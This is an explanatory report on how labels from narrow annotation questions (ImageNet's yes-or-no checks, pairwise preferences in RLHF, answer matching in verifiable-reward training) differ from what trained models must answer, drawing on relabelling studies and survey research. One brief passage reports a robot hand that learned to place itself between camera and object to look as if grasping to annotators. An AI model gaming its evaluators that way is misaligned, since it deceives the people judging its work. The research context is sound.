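# When annotators check a narrower question than the trained model must answer

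## What does it mean to check a narrower question than the model is asked?

Much of machine learning depends on labelled examples. A label is the answer paired with an example during training, such as the word "whippet" for a photograph or a mark showing which of two replies is better. Annotators are the people who supply labels, though a program can supply them when the answer is easy to test. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs differ from the labels.

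This report discusses classifiers and language models. A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and scores every class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces a reply by drawing one token after another. Researchers call a language model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over whole replies to a prompt.

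People find it slow and expensive to answer the model's question from scratch, so dataset builders often give annotators an easier one. The *checked question* is the question actually put to the annotator, test or grader that produced the label. The *asked question* is the one the trained model has to answer in use. The *format gap* is the difference between them. Three common cases:

| Case | Checked question | What the training loss takes the label to mean | Asked question |
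|---|---|---|---|
| One image label | Does this picture contain a whippet? | "Whippet" is right and the other 999 classes are wrong | Which of 1,000 classes fits this picture? |
| Two replies | Which of these two is better? | The chosen reply deserves the higher score, on a scale that covers all replies | What would be a good reply to this prompt? |
| A final answer | Does the last number match the reference? | Every token of the response deserves the same reward | How does one solve this problem, or is the answer unknown? |

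The first row describes ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that its annotators never chose among the classes and did not know what the other classes were. An annotator can therefore answer the checked question sensibly and still leave a poor label in place. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "quill", which seems reasonable until one learns that "feather boa" is also one of the classes.

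### How comparisons and matched answers become training

The second row covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy, which is the language model being trained. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to answer questions from example replies. The model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts, and annotators mark the one they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score the quality of a reply to a given prompt with a single number. The policy then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to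 make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Developers can repeat this process several times.

People answer a question at only one point in that sequence, and they judge only replies that some version of the model happened to write. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, notes that this kind of training works only on sampled replies. Sampling therefore limits which behaviour people can judge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the chosen reply need not be correct. It only has to be preferred to the alternatives shown, and all of the replies may be wrong.

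There are still good reasons to ask the narrower question. Lambert argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. Comparisons also help with the inconsistency of absolute reward scores, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives as the reason for showing people two outputs at a time.

In the third row, an automatic check replaces the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. A response gets a fixed positive reward if the check finds its answer correct, and zero otherwise. Training samples several answers to each of several questions, shifts the parameters towards the correct answers, and then repeats the process on the same questions.

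Lambert illustrates the check with the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. The model lists the primes, adds them up and puts its result in a marked box, and a simple text search compares the contents of the box with 77. An honest "I don't know" gets zero, the same as a wrong number. The reasoning is not checked, so a response that wrongly counted 1 as a prime and then lost a unit in the addition would also end at 77 and get the full reward. The training step does not correct this error. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that all tokens of a response receive the same reward, so the faulty step about the number 1 is reinforced as much as the sound ones.

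### Choosing from one set, learning from another

Research on robots that learn what people want offers a general way to describe the problem. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. A person who compares two robot movements chooses from exactly those two, while a person who demonstrates a task implicitly chooses from all the movements they could have shown. The learner cannot observe an implicit set, so it has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues call this risky because the assumption may be wrong.

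*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot infers a person's preferences from their choices but is wrong about which options they were choosing between. In its opening example, a shop stocks an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

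The formal version rests on a standard model of imperfect choice, the Boltzmann model. Write $r_\theta(c)$ for the value of option $c$ if the person's wishes are $\theta$, and $C$ for the choice set. In the simple case where options need no translation into robot behaviour, the probability that the person picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

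The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person takes the best option. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use. The learner applies Bayes' rule, reweighting each hypothesis about the person's wishes in proportion to the probability it gave to the observed choice. The choice set appears only in the sum in the denominator. If the person chose from $C_{Human}$ and the learner sums over a different set $C_{Robot}$, the learner draws the wrong inference from a correctly recorded choice.

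For example, suppose an annotator gives a yes-or-no answer to a proposed option $a$ and never sees a rival option $b$. Set $\beta$ to 1 and let "no" be worth 0. Option $a$ is worth 2 under both of two hypotheses, while $b$ is worth 1 under the first and 3 under the second.

$$P(\text{yes} \mid a=2,\ b=1) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

$$P(\text{yes} \mid a=2,\ b=3) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

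The value of $b$ appears on neither right-hand side, so a "yes" cannot favour one hypothesis over the other. The "yes" is evidence that $a$ fits, and a learner that already gave $b$ a low probability will end up preferring $a$, but its estimate of $b$ predates the annotator's answer. A learner that wrongly treats the "yes" as a choice of $a$ over $b$ would instead compute probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and multiply the odds on the first hypothesis by 2.7.

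How much harm such a mistake does depends on how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the person's real one. Freedman and colleagues sort the cases by whether the best option overall was open to the person (A) or only in the assumed set (B), and by whether the assumed set is smaller than the real one (1), larger (2) or partly overlapping (3). B1 cannot occur, because a smaller set contained in the real one has no options that the person lacked. They then simulated people giving demonstrations in four gridworlds (maps of 20 by 20 squares with lava patches and a goal) and ran 24 trials for each class. Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the assumed set instead of what it would have inferred from the real one. Negative regret means that the mistake helped.

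| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Larger | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The A figures are indistinguishable from zero given their spread, and the median regret was zero in every class. The average for B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In those runs the simulated person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot assumed that better routes were also available, so it saw the person pick the worst option and inferred that the person liked long routes through lava.

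A proof explains the near-zero results in A1 and A2. It assumes that any pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order, and that the person would give the same feedback from either set. Swapping the sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, so expected regret is zero. This gives little reassurance about labelling, where the mismatch tends to go in one direction because the annotator considered one class while the loss is computed as if they had chosen among a thousand.

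In the table's terms, an image label is like A2 when the proposed label was the best of the thousand, and like B2 when a better one existed that nobody showed the annotator. This helps explain why narrow checks so often work. The annotator's "yes" confirms only that the proposed label fits the image, but the loss is computed as if that label were the best of the thousand. This assumption is true whenever the search engine or model proposed the right label. On the other images, the model is trained toward a worse label than the best one available.

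A small wrong assumption about which options a person considered can cause a large error. In a fifth gridworld, Freedman and colleagues had the simulated person consider only routes that end at the goal, as people might, since "goal" suggests an ending. The robot assumed the person had also considered one other route, which avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The best route the person did consider was long and crossed lava. From that single demonstration, the robot got the person's values badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666.

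All of these are toy experiments with simulated people. Except in the fifth gridworld, the choice sets are drawn at random, which the paper calls unrealistic. The experiments also concern demonstrations, where the choice set is hidden. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports other work in which the Boltzmann model was robust to quite a range of wrong assumptions, again mostly for learning from demonstrations. In a pairwise comparison, the learner knows both options, so a reward model can be fitted with the correct set. The gap appears one step later, when the policy must find a good reply among all possible replies using scores learned from pairs.

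### Why more annotators do not close the gap

Label noise is the more familiar worry about annotation. People get tired, click the wrong box or hurry because they are paid per item. If their mistakes are independent, adding annotators makes the majority more reliable. When each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time, and larger panels do better still. But the panel converges on the right answer to the question it checked. In the calculation above, ten annotators who all say "yes" to $a$ give the learner no information about $b$. If the learner started from even odds and mistook each "yes" for a choice of $a$ over $b$, it would by then put the odds on its first hypothesis at about 22,000 to 1. Each additional "yes" would make it more confident, even though no annotator had compared $a$ with $b$.

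Careful annotators can produce such errors too. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle it looked to the annotators as if it were reaching for the object.

Prejudice is a separate matter because it depends on who the annotators are. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's published procedure selected evaluators partly for their agreement with the researchers' own judgements, which may have biased the preferences it collected. A different group of people might correct that, but would not remove the kind of bias that *ECCV Caption* (2022), a study of image captions, distinguishes from human bias. That kind arises when a model selects the candidate labels annotators see, which limits the labels they can give, whatever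 their views.

The distinction is not exact, because the form of a question can also change how annotators answer. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) describes a default effect, in which annotators choose a class more often simply because the system proposed it. Like prejudice, this error affects annotators' judgment, but it comes from the format. A larger panel will not average it out because it biases answers in one direction.

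The practical way to tell these causes apart is to keep the same annotators and change the question. Tsipras and colleagues came close to doing this with ImageNet, using untrained crowd workers throughout. The workers often accepted several labels for what they took to be a single object when they saw the labels one at a time, and the findings did not seem to depend on the number of annotators. They settled on substantially fewer labels when they saw the candidates together and had to pick one for the main object.

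## What did ImageNet's yes-or-no check leave undecided, and what did models learn from it?

Each ImageNet image got its label from a search query. Annotators could keep or discard the image, but they could not change its label. Tsipras and colleagues describe this process in detail.

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". For each class, they queried several search engines with the synonyms, versions that added a word from the parent class ("whippet dog"), and translations into other languages. Each image returned for "whippet" had "whippet" as its *proposed label*, meaning a label that a search engine or a model suggests before any person sees the item.

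The creators then recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Annotators read a description of one class, with links to Wikipedia, and looked at a grid of images. They were told to tick every image that contained an object of that class and to ignore clutter and other objects. Several annotators saw each grid, and an image entered the dataset if a "convincing majority" ticked it. The threshold varied by class.

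A photograph of a guitarist on a stage fits two ImageNet classes, "stage" and "acoustic guitar". A photograph of a single terrier could pass for several of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds, which most people cannot tell apart. In both cases, the search query that retrieved the photograph determines its label.

### What a classifier learns from labels like these

A little probability shows what happens when a classifier trains on such labels. Take a group of images that look alike to the classifier, and call a typical one $x$. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the rate at which searches propose label $y$ for such images, and $a(y \mid x)$ the rate at which annotators then accept it. An image enters the dataset with label $y$ only if both things happen, so among the images that survive, the share with label $y$ is

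$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, a(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, a(y' \mid x)}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the label frequencies in the data. A well-trained classifier's probabilities therefore approach $p$, and it predicts the class with the largest product of proposal rate and acceptance rate.

Say that searches propose label A for 80% of these images and label B for 20%, and that annotators accept A 60% of the time and B 90% of the time. Then

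$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.48}{0.66} \approx 0.73$$

and $p(B \mid x) \approx 0.27$. The model answers A, even though people accept B far more often. Searches propose A four times as often as B, while annotators accept B only one and a half times as often as A, so the searches win.

Adding annotators can make this slightly worse. If single annotators accept A at a rate of 0.6 and B at 0.9, a simple majority of nine passes A 73% of the time and B 99.9% of the time, and the model's probability for A rises to 0.75. With a very large panel, both labels nearly always pass, and the model learns the proposal rates, 0.8 and 0.2. A stricter threshold helps. If seven of the nine must agree, A passes only 23% of the time and B 95%, so the model gives the two labels almost equal probability. But this works only because annotators accept the labels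 at clearly different rates, and no threshold can separate similar classes that they accept about equally often.

Part of the problem is that ImageNet discards the "no" answers. The Open Images dataset, described in *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018), uses much the same narrow question but keeps both answers. Its creators collected about 9 million photographs from Flickr without searching for class names. They used image classifiers to propose labels from 19,794 classes, then asked people whether a proposed class was present. For the training images, they sampled proposals across the whole range of classifier scores, so annotators saw unlikely labels as well as likely ones. The training set contains 13.4 million positive labels and 14.4 million negative ones, and any label that nobody checked counts as unknown.

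A model trained on these verdicts class by class can estimate the acceptance rates themselves, because the data include rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. If the choice of which labels to check depended only on the image, the model in the example would learn roughly 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, whatever the proposal rates, and would therefore prefer B.

Open Images still has gaps. Its training images average 2.4 positive labels each, while its validation and test images average 8.8. Kuznetsova and colleagues attribute the difference to a denser set of proposals for validation and testing, which suggests that many objects in the training images have no label because no classifier proposed one to an annotator. And even when a picture is labeled with both a guitar and a stage, the labels don't specify which one a model should name if it may name only one.

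### Confirming and choosing, on the same images

To measure how often ImageNet kept the search engine's label when people would have preferred another, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images from its validation set, ten per class. ImageNet's creators had reserved this set for testing models and labelled it in the same way as the training images.

To find rival labels, the researchers pooled the top five predictions from each of ten classifiers and added the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 labels per image. Nine annotators then did the original yes-or-no task for each label. A label's *selection frequency* is the share of annotators who said it fit the image. For the 6,761 images where a rival label had at least some support, new annotators saw the image with its most plausible labels, usually a handful. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main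 one.

On the yes-or-no task, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the images, and at least half as often for more than 70%. This was partly because some images contained several objects, but annotators also accepted as many as ten labels for a single object.

The choosing task showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 images contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. A model trained to name the main object would therefore have the wrong target on about 30% of the multi-object images.

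Annotators settled on far fewer labels when they had to choose, partly because the rules allowed each of them only one per object. This rule didn't guarantee the drop, because nine people could still pick different labels, and the researchers counted every label that at least two people had chosen. Even when they had to choose, annotators' label for the main object matched ImageNet's on only about 80% of images, although the ImageNet label was always among the options.

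The 40% figure should be read with caution because it rests on a comparison that is somewhat unfair to the original labels. Every ImageNet label had already passed one vote, some by luck, so a second group of annotators will tend to accept those labels less often. The rival labels had not been filtered this way. But the results hardly changed when Tsipras and colleagues used five annotators instead of nine, which should have increased the bias. The bias also doesn't affect the choosing task, which produced the 650 images.

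### The same bias in a copy of ImageNet

Selection frequency caused more trouble when Recht and colleagues tried to replicate ImageNet's test set in 2019. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) recount the episode in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Recht's team built the new set, ImageNetV2, from Flickr images, using the same annotation procedure and matching the selection frequencies of the new images to those of the old ones. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in the matching, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

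When 70% of a new panel accept the label of an old ImageNet image, the true acceptance rate is probably higher, because an earlier panel had already accepted the label. A fresh image that also scores 70% has not passed an earlier panel. Matching old and fresh images by measured frequency is therefore biased, since people will on average find the fresh images harder to recognise as members of their class.

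Anzaku and colleagues propose another cause, that ImageNetV2 has more images with several valid labels. They tested 315 models, allowed each model as many guesses per image as the image had valid labels, and found that the accuracy gap between the old and new sets shrank substantially. But the number of such images seems unlikely to account for much of the drop by itself. They cite a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from each set, in which 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels. Models score roughly 10 points lower on multi-object images, so a rise of 4.4 percentage points in their share should lower accuracy by less than half a point. To explain more of the drop, the multi-label images in ImageNetV2 would also have to be harder than those in the original set.

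### How many labels are wrong?

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelling all 50,000 validation images. They trained seven annotators in-house and divided the thousand classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that annotators would see easily confused classes together. Before labelling a class, annotators studied its pictures and wrote a working definition. They could then record several classes per image and draw a box around each object. The categories in the resulting dataset, ReImageNet, show the different ways the old labels fail.

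| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, and the old label names it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, and the old label names one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid class, and the old label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, and the old label names none of them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the old labels are wrong and that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels. The last three rows add up to 6,036 images, so the 12% evidently includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class.

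The format gap is clearest in the 30.6%, where the annotators' "yes" was correct. The 12% is more mixed. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a careful annotator should have answered "no". Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, and the two snakes look nearly identical to a non-expert. Asking annotators to choose between the two names would have helped only if they knew snakes.

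The share of images with more than one label also depends on what relabellers look for. It was 14.9% in the relabelling from *Are we done with ImageNet?* and 21.6% in the sample that Tsipras and colleagues studied. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, partly because they first asked annotators to label every object in the picture. After finding that annotators were zooming in on things a few dozen pixels across, they limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing.

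The new labels also cast doubt on some of the earlier corrections. Tsipras and colleagues' annotators had given 1,327 images a single label that contradicted ImageNet's. Predictions from EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet, match those crowd labels on 16% of the images and the 2026 labels on 77%. For GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the match rises from 29% to 58%. Some of this increase comes from the 2026 labels allowing several answers per image, but many of the crowd's corrections also appear to have been wrong. The annotators were untrained, and although a better question made them more consistent, it didn't teach them the classes.

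### Did models learn the quirks, or only lose marks for them?

If an image shows a guitar on a stage and the recorded label is "acoustic guitar", the benchmark counts "stage" as an error even though that answer is also correct. Such scoring errors account for much of the apparent damage to models. Tsipras and colleagues found that every model they tested was about 10 percentage points less accurate on multi-object images, but the gap nearly disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the image.

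Expert review also found that a model made many fewer mistakes than its score implied. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on 20,000 images when scored against labels that already allowed several answers. A panel of five decided that about 44% of these were not mistakes. Around 40% of the remaining errors were ones that most people would not make, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

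Unfair marking can't explain everything, though, because models match the recorded label more often than they should. *Are we done with ImageNet?* tests this directly with new labels, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"). Its researchers showed annotators up to eight candidate labels together and asked for a yes, no or maybe on each. When all their models agreed with the old label, they kept it without asking anyone. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images.

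They then imagined a guesser who knows every valid label for an image and picks one at random. If ImageNet's choice among valid labels were arbitrary, no model could match ImageNet's label more often than this guesser. For images labeled "desktop computer", the guesser would match the label 29.9% of the time, because most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. For "cucumber", the figures were 74.2% for the guesser and 93.2% for Noisy Student. The best models clearly outdid the guesser across the 253 classes with this kind of ambiguity.

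On the 650 images where people chose a main object different from the one in the ImageNet label, models still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. This counts against a possible innocent explanation for some of the results above, that ImageNet's labels usually name the most prominent object and models have learned to do the same.

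The class "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the Prussian army, shows this pattern. Pictures with this label usually show a soldier, and annotators asked for the main object tend to say "military uniform", while models predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models have learned that uniforms often appear in pictures from the "pickelhaube" class, while the helmet rarely appears in pictures from the "military uniform" class. They did not test this by altering the images, but the formula for $p$ predicts it. A search for "pickelhaube" returns men in uniform, and a search for "military uniform" rarely returns the helmet. Nearly all pictures that contain both will therefore have come from the first search, so "pickelhaube" is the best guess at the recorded label.

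The models may still recognise the uniform. Anzaku and colleagues pasted cut-out objects from ImageNet onto a black background to remove any clues from the scene about which objects belonged together. Models trained on single labels could still pick out several objects in the same picture. They seem to have learned from ImageNet's labels to name certain objects first.

Models learned no preference between labels when the searches gave no clue to which one was recorded. Annotators accept both "rifle" and "assault rifle" for pictures from either class, and there are several such pairs. Models do well on some of them anyway, probably because the two searches returned visibly different pictures. On others, the best models get less than 40% of the images right and do no better than chance at telling the two classes apart. Better models have made almost no progress on these pairs. Careless setup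 is partly to blame. The classes "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" have overlapping names, and the Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" also overlapped. If both searches return the same mix of pictures and annotators approve everything, no classifier can do better than chance.

### Models that never trained on ImageNet's labels

If classifiers have learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels, correcting those labels should raise their scores less than it raises the scores of models trained on other data. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested this on 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, which they had relabelled with several labels where needed. Of the 13 models they compared, some were trained on ImageNet's labels, others were trained on pictures paired with text and match an image to the closest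 class name, and others are general-purpose language models that accept images and write an answer.

The table gives a selection. Its last two columns cover only images with a single valid label.

| Model | How it assigns a class | Change with new labels (points) | Accuracy where old label was right | Accuracy where old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | −0.1 | 96.4% | 26.8% |
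| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | +0.7 | 95.1% | 27.2% |
| DINOv3, neighbour version | Copies labels of similar ImageNet images | +1.4 | 92.5% | 27.1% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Matches image to class names | +3.0 | 92.6% | 33.9% |
| DINOv3, text version | Matches image to class names | +4.1 | 90.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | Writes an answer | +6.0 | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | Writes an answer | +8.3 | 71.1% | 39.0% |
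| PaliGemma 2 | Writes an answer | +10.8 | 41.5% | 24.8% |

The two DINOv3 rows are the most useful to compare because both models come from the same family. One finds the most similar images in ImageNet's training set and uses their labels, while the other relies on class names. The model that uses ImageNet's labels does better where the old label was right and 9 points worse where it was wrong. This isn't a clean experiment because the models differ in size, but the model that does worse where the old label was wrong is the larger one.

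The gains in the third column are weaker evidence than they look. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct on the 1,345 images that contained no valid class, so every model got full marks on 4.3% of the test. This raised scores most for models that had not been matching the old, wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues repeated the comparison without such images, using the full validation set and partly different models. The gains were smaller, from 0.05 points for EVA-02 to 6.09 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, but models trained on ImageNet's labels still gained least.

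A weak model might also gain a lot simply because it starts with many more supposed errors that lenient labels could turn into correct answers. PaliGemma 2 started at 37% and EVA-02 at 90%.

Headroom can't explain the last column, where the order of the models reverses. On the full validation set, the three general-purpose models trail the ImageNet-trained classifiers by at least 12 points where the old label was right. Where the old label was wrong and the image has one valid class, they lead by about 46% to 36%.

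If the relabellers mistakenly overturned a correct label, a model that gives the right answer is counted as wrong, and scores fall most for the models most likely to agree with the old label. Such mistakes were not rare. When Kisel and colleagues' annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, this time seeing several models' suggestions, they dropped the new label entirely in about half of the single-label cases. From the start, ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, and during verification they saw answers from general-purpose models. Both kinds of suggestion could also have biased the new labels towards models of the same kind.

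A small set of images relabelled by an expert partly avoids this problem. It contains 159 images from four classes: weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. Relying on a word to decide the label caused many errors in two of these classes. "Polecat" can also mean a skunk in some varieties of English, and only about a third of the pictures in that class show the intended European polecat. The black-footed ferret is an endangered wild animal, but nearly all the pictures in its class show pet ferrets.

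On the 112 images where the expert agreed with ImageNet, the three ImageNet-trained classifiers, GPT-4o and the largest SigLIP 2 model all scored between 87% and 93%. On the 47 where the expert disagreed, the classifiers fell to between 55% and 57%, while GPT-4o scored 74% and SigLIP 2 scored 89%. The same pattern therefore appears with labels from someone who knew the animals, but 47 images is a small sample, and two of the general-purpose models did worse on them than the classifiers. Avoiding ImageNet's labels helps only if a model has learned the animals from another source, which probably also explains why PaliGemma 2 came last in the table.

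Together, these comparisons make it likely that classifiers learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. It is harder to say how many, because that depends on which of the disputed new labels are right.

### How models came to outdo their labels

ImageNet remained useful despite its yes-or-no check. Tsipras and colleagues found that as models became more accurate, people also accepted their predictions more often, by more than the rise in accuracy could explain. Annotators found the best models' predictions almost as acceptable as ImageNet's own labels. The finding also held when people chose the main object, which matters because the yes-or-no task alone is too permissive to show much.

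The original ImageNet labels agree with the ReaL labels on 90.0% of images. Noisy Student and another classifier, BiT-L, did slightly better, each agreeing on about 90.5%.

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on because it learns from many similar images. If a search for "whippet" returns the occasional greyhound, most pictures of similar greyhounds will still have the right label, and the model will learn that one. It learns an error only when the error recurs across images that look alike, as it does with pet ferrets or soldiers in spiked helmets. By ReImageNet's count, the old label names a valid class in 88% of images, so the majority is usually right. That is a respectable result for a method that let untrained people sort more than a million images into a thousand classes.

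The benefit shrank as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* divides its models into a weaker and a stronger half. An extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker models, but only 0.51 among the stronger ones. The researchers attribute much of the difference to models that had started to fit the peculiarities of the labels.

### What happens after retraining

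The most direct way to find out what models learned from the labels is to change the labels and train again. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are far too many to relabel as carefully as the validation set was, so researchers have used models to relabel them.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* filters out training images with suspicious labels. It splits the training images into ten parts, trains BiT-L on nine, and uses that model to predict the labels of the tenth. After repeating this for every part, it discards each image whose label disagrees with the prediction, which leaves about 90% of the data. It also tests a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a high score for one class need not lower the others.

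The ReaL accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 82.5% after 90 passes through the data to 81.6% after 900 when it trained with the original labels and the usual loss. With the cleaned labels alone, it rose from 82.8% to 83.3%, and with both the cleaned labels and the changed loss, it reached 84.1%. The model had evidently learned some of the bad labels during the extra training on the original data. Together, the two changes also raised accuracy on the original ImageNet labels, from 75.9% to 78.5% after 900 passes.

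*Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes the opposite approach, adding labels instead of removing images. A strong classifier, trained on a large extra source of images, assigned several classes to each region of every training image. Models trained on these labels did better on ImageNet, on tasks that require several labels per image, and on other tasks the researchers transferred them to. Vasudevan and colleagues describe the improvements on ImageNet as small.

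In both cases a classifier did the relabelling, so some of ImageNet's labelling biases may have passed into the new data. The test in the cleaning experiment was also not fully independent, because BiT-L was used to choose which training images to keep and was one of the six models whose suggested labels annotators judged when they made the ReaL labels.

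## Why does the form of a question change the answers annotators give?

Many of the ImageNet errors above arose because models were trained on honest answers to one question as if they were answers to another. The form of a question can also change the answers people give. Survey researchers have studied this effect for decades, and some of their results apply to labelling.

### Asking about each item separately

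A survey question can let people tick every item on a list that applies to them, or require a yes or no for each item. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, randomly assigned students at Washington State University to one form or the other. Some questions were factual, such as which food vendors the students used, and others asked for opinions, such as which descriptions fit the campus. Students endorsed more items on the yes-or-no form in all 16 comparisons, with an average of 5.0 per question against 4.1 on the list form.

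One possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Smyth and colleagues tested this by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of the yes-or-no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have drawn answers away from "yes", but it didn't. The researchers favour another explanation, that a list lets people stop reading early. Students took about two and a half times as long over the yes-or-no questions. Those who spent longer than average on a list ticked 5.6 items, against 3.7 for the rest, although ticking more boxes also takes more time. The quicker students tended to pick items near the top.

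*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) also concludes that the yes-or-no form is more accurate. Lau and Kennedy asked 4,581 American adults about twelve unpleasant experiences, and more people reported each one in the yes-or-no form, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 52% said that a mechanic or repairman had overcharged them, while only 36% ticked the same item on a list. Lau and Kennedy argue that people have little reason to invent a bankruptcy or a stay in rehab, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth.

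That argument works less well for vague questions. In an earlier experiment, also by the Pew Research Center, 78% of people said yes to "honor and duty are my core values", while 44% ticked it on a list. There is no obvious reason to think the higher figure is right.

*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with British adults and found a larger gap. On average, 60.9% of people endorsed each of eight ways to reduce poverty when they answered yes or no to each one, against 35.9% when they picked from a list. People again took longer over the yes-or-no questions, which may mean they thought harder. But two other signs of more careful thought did not reappear. People who spent at least the average time on the list endorsed only 3.7 of the eight proposals, while people who answered yes or no endorsed 5.3. People who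 hurried through the list were no more likely than the rest to pick only from its top half.

The researchers then asked 37 people how they had reached their answers. Nearly all the careless answers were "yes", and people who thought "it depends" mostly said "yes" too. About half of the 37 had been chosen because they had earlier agreed with opposite statements, so the interviews show how acquiescence happens but not how common it is.

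The yes-or-no form therefore seems to lead annotators to mark items they would skip on a list, and sometimes to answer "yes" when they are unsure. The second effect probably matters more when the question is vague.

Acquiescence also makes it hard to separate errors caused by a question's form from errors caused by carelessness. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* discusses experiments by Hill and Roberts (2023), who gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence inflates estimates of how many people hold conspiratorial beliefs. The paper traces one pattern in their data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and warns that attention checks alone do not fully solve the problem. Careless answers to yes-or-no questions tend to be "yes", which does more harm than if they were split evenly between "yes" and "no".

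For image labels, this gives even more influence to the search engine or model that proposes them. In the earlier example, if half of the "no" answers became "yes", the acceptance rate would rise from 60% to 80% for label A and from 90% to 95% for label B. The trained model's probability for A would then rise from 0.73 to 0.77.

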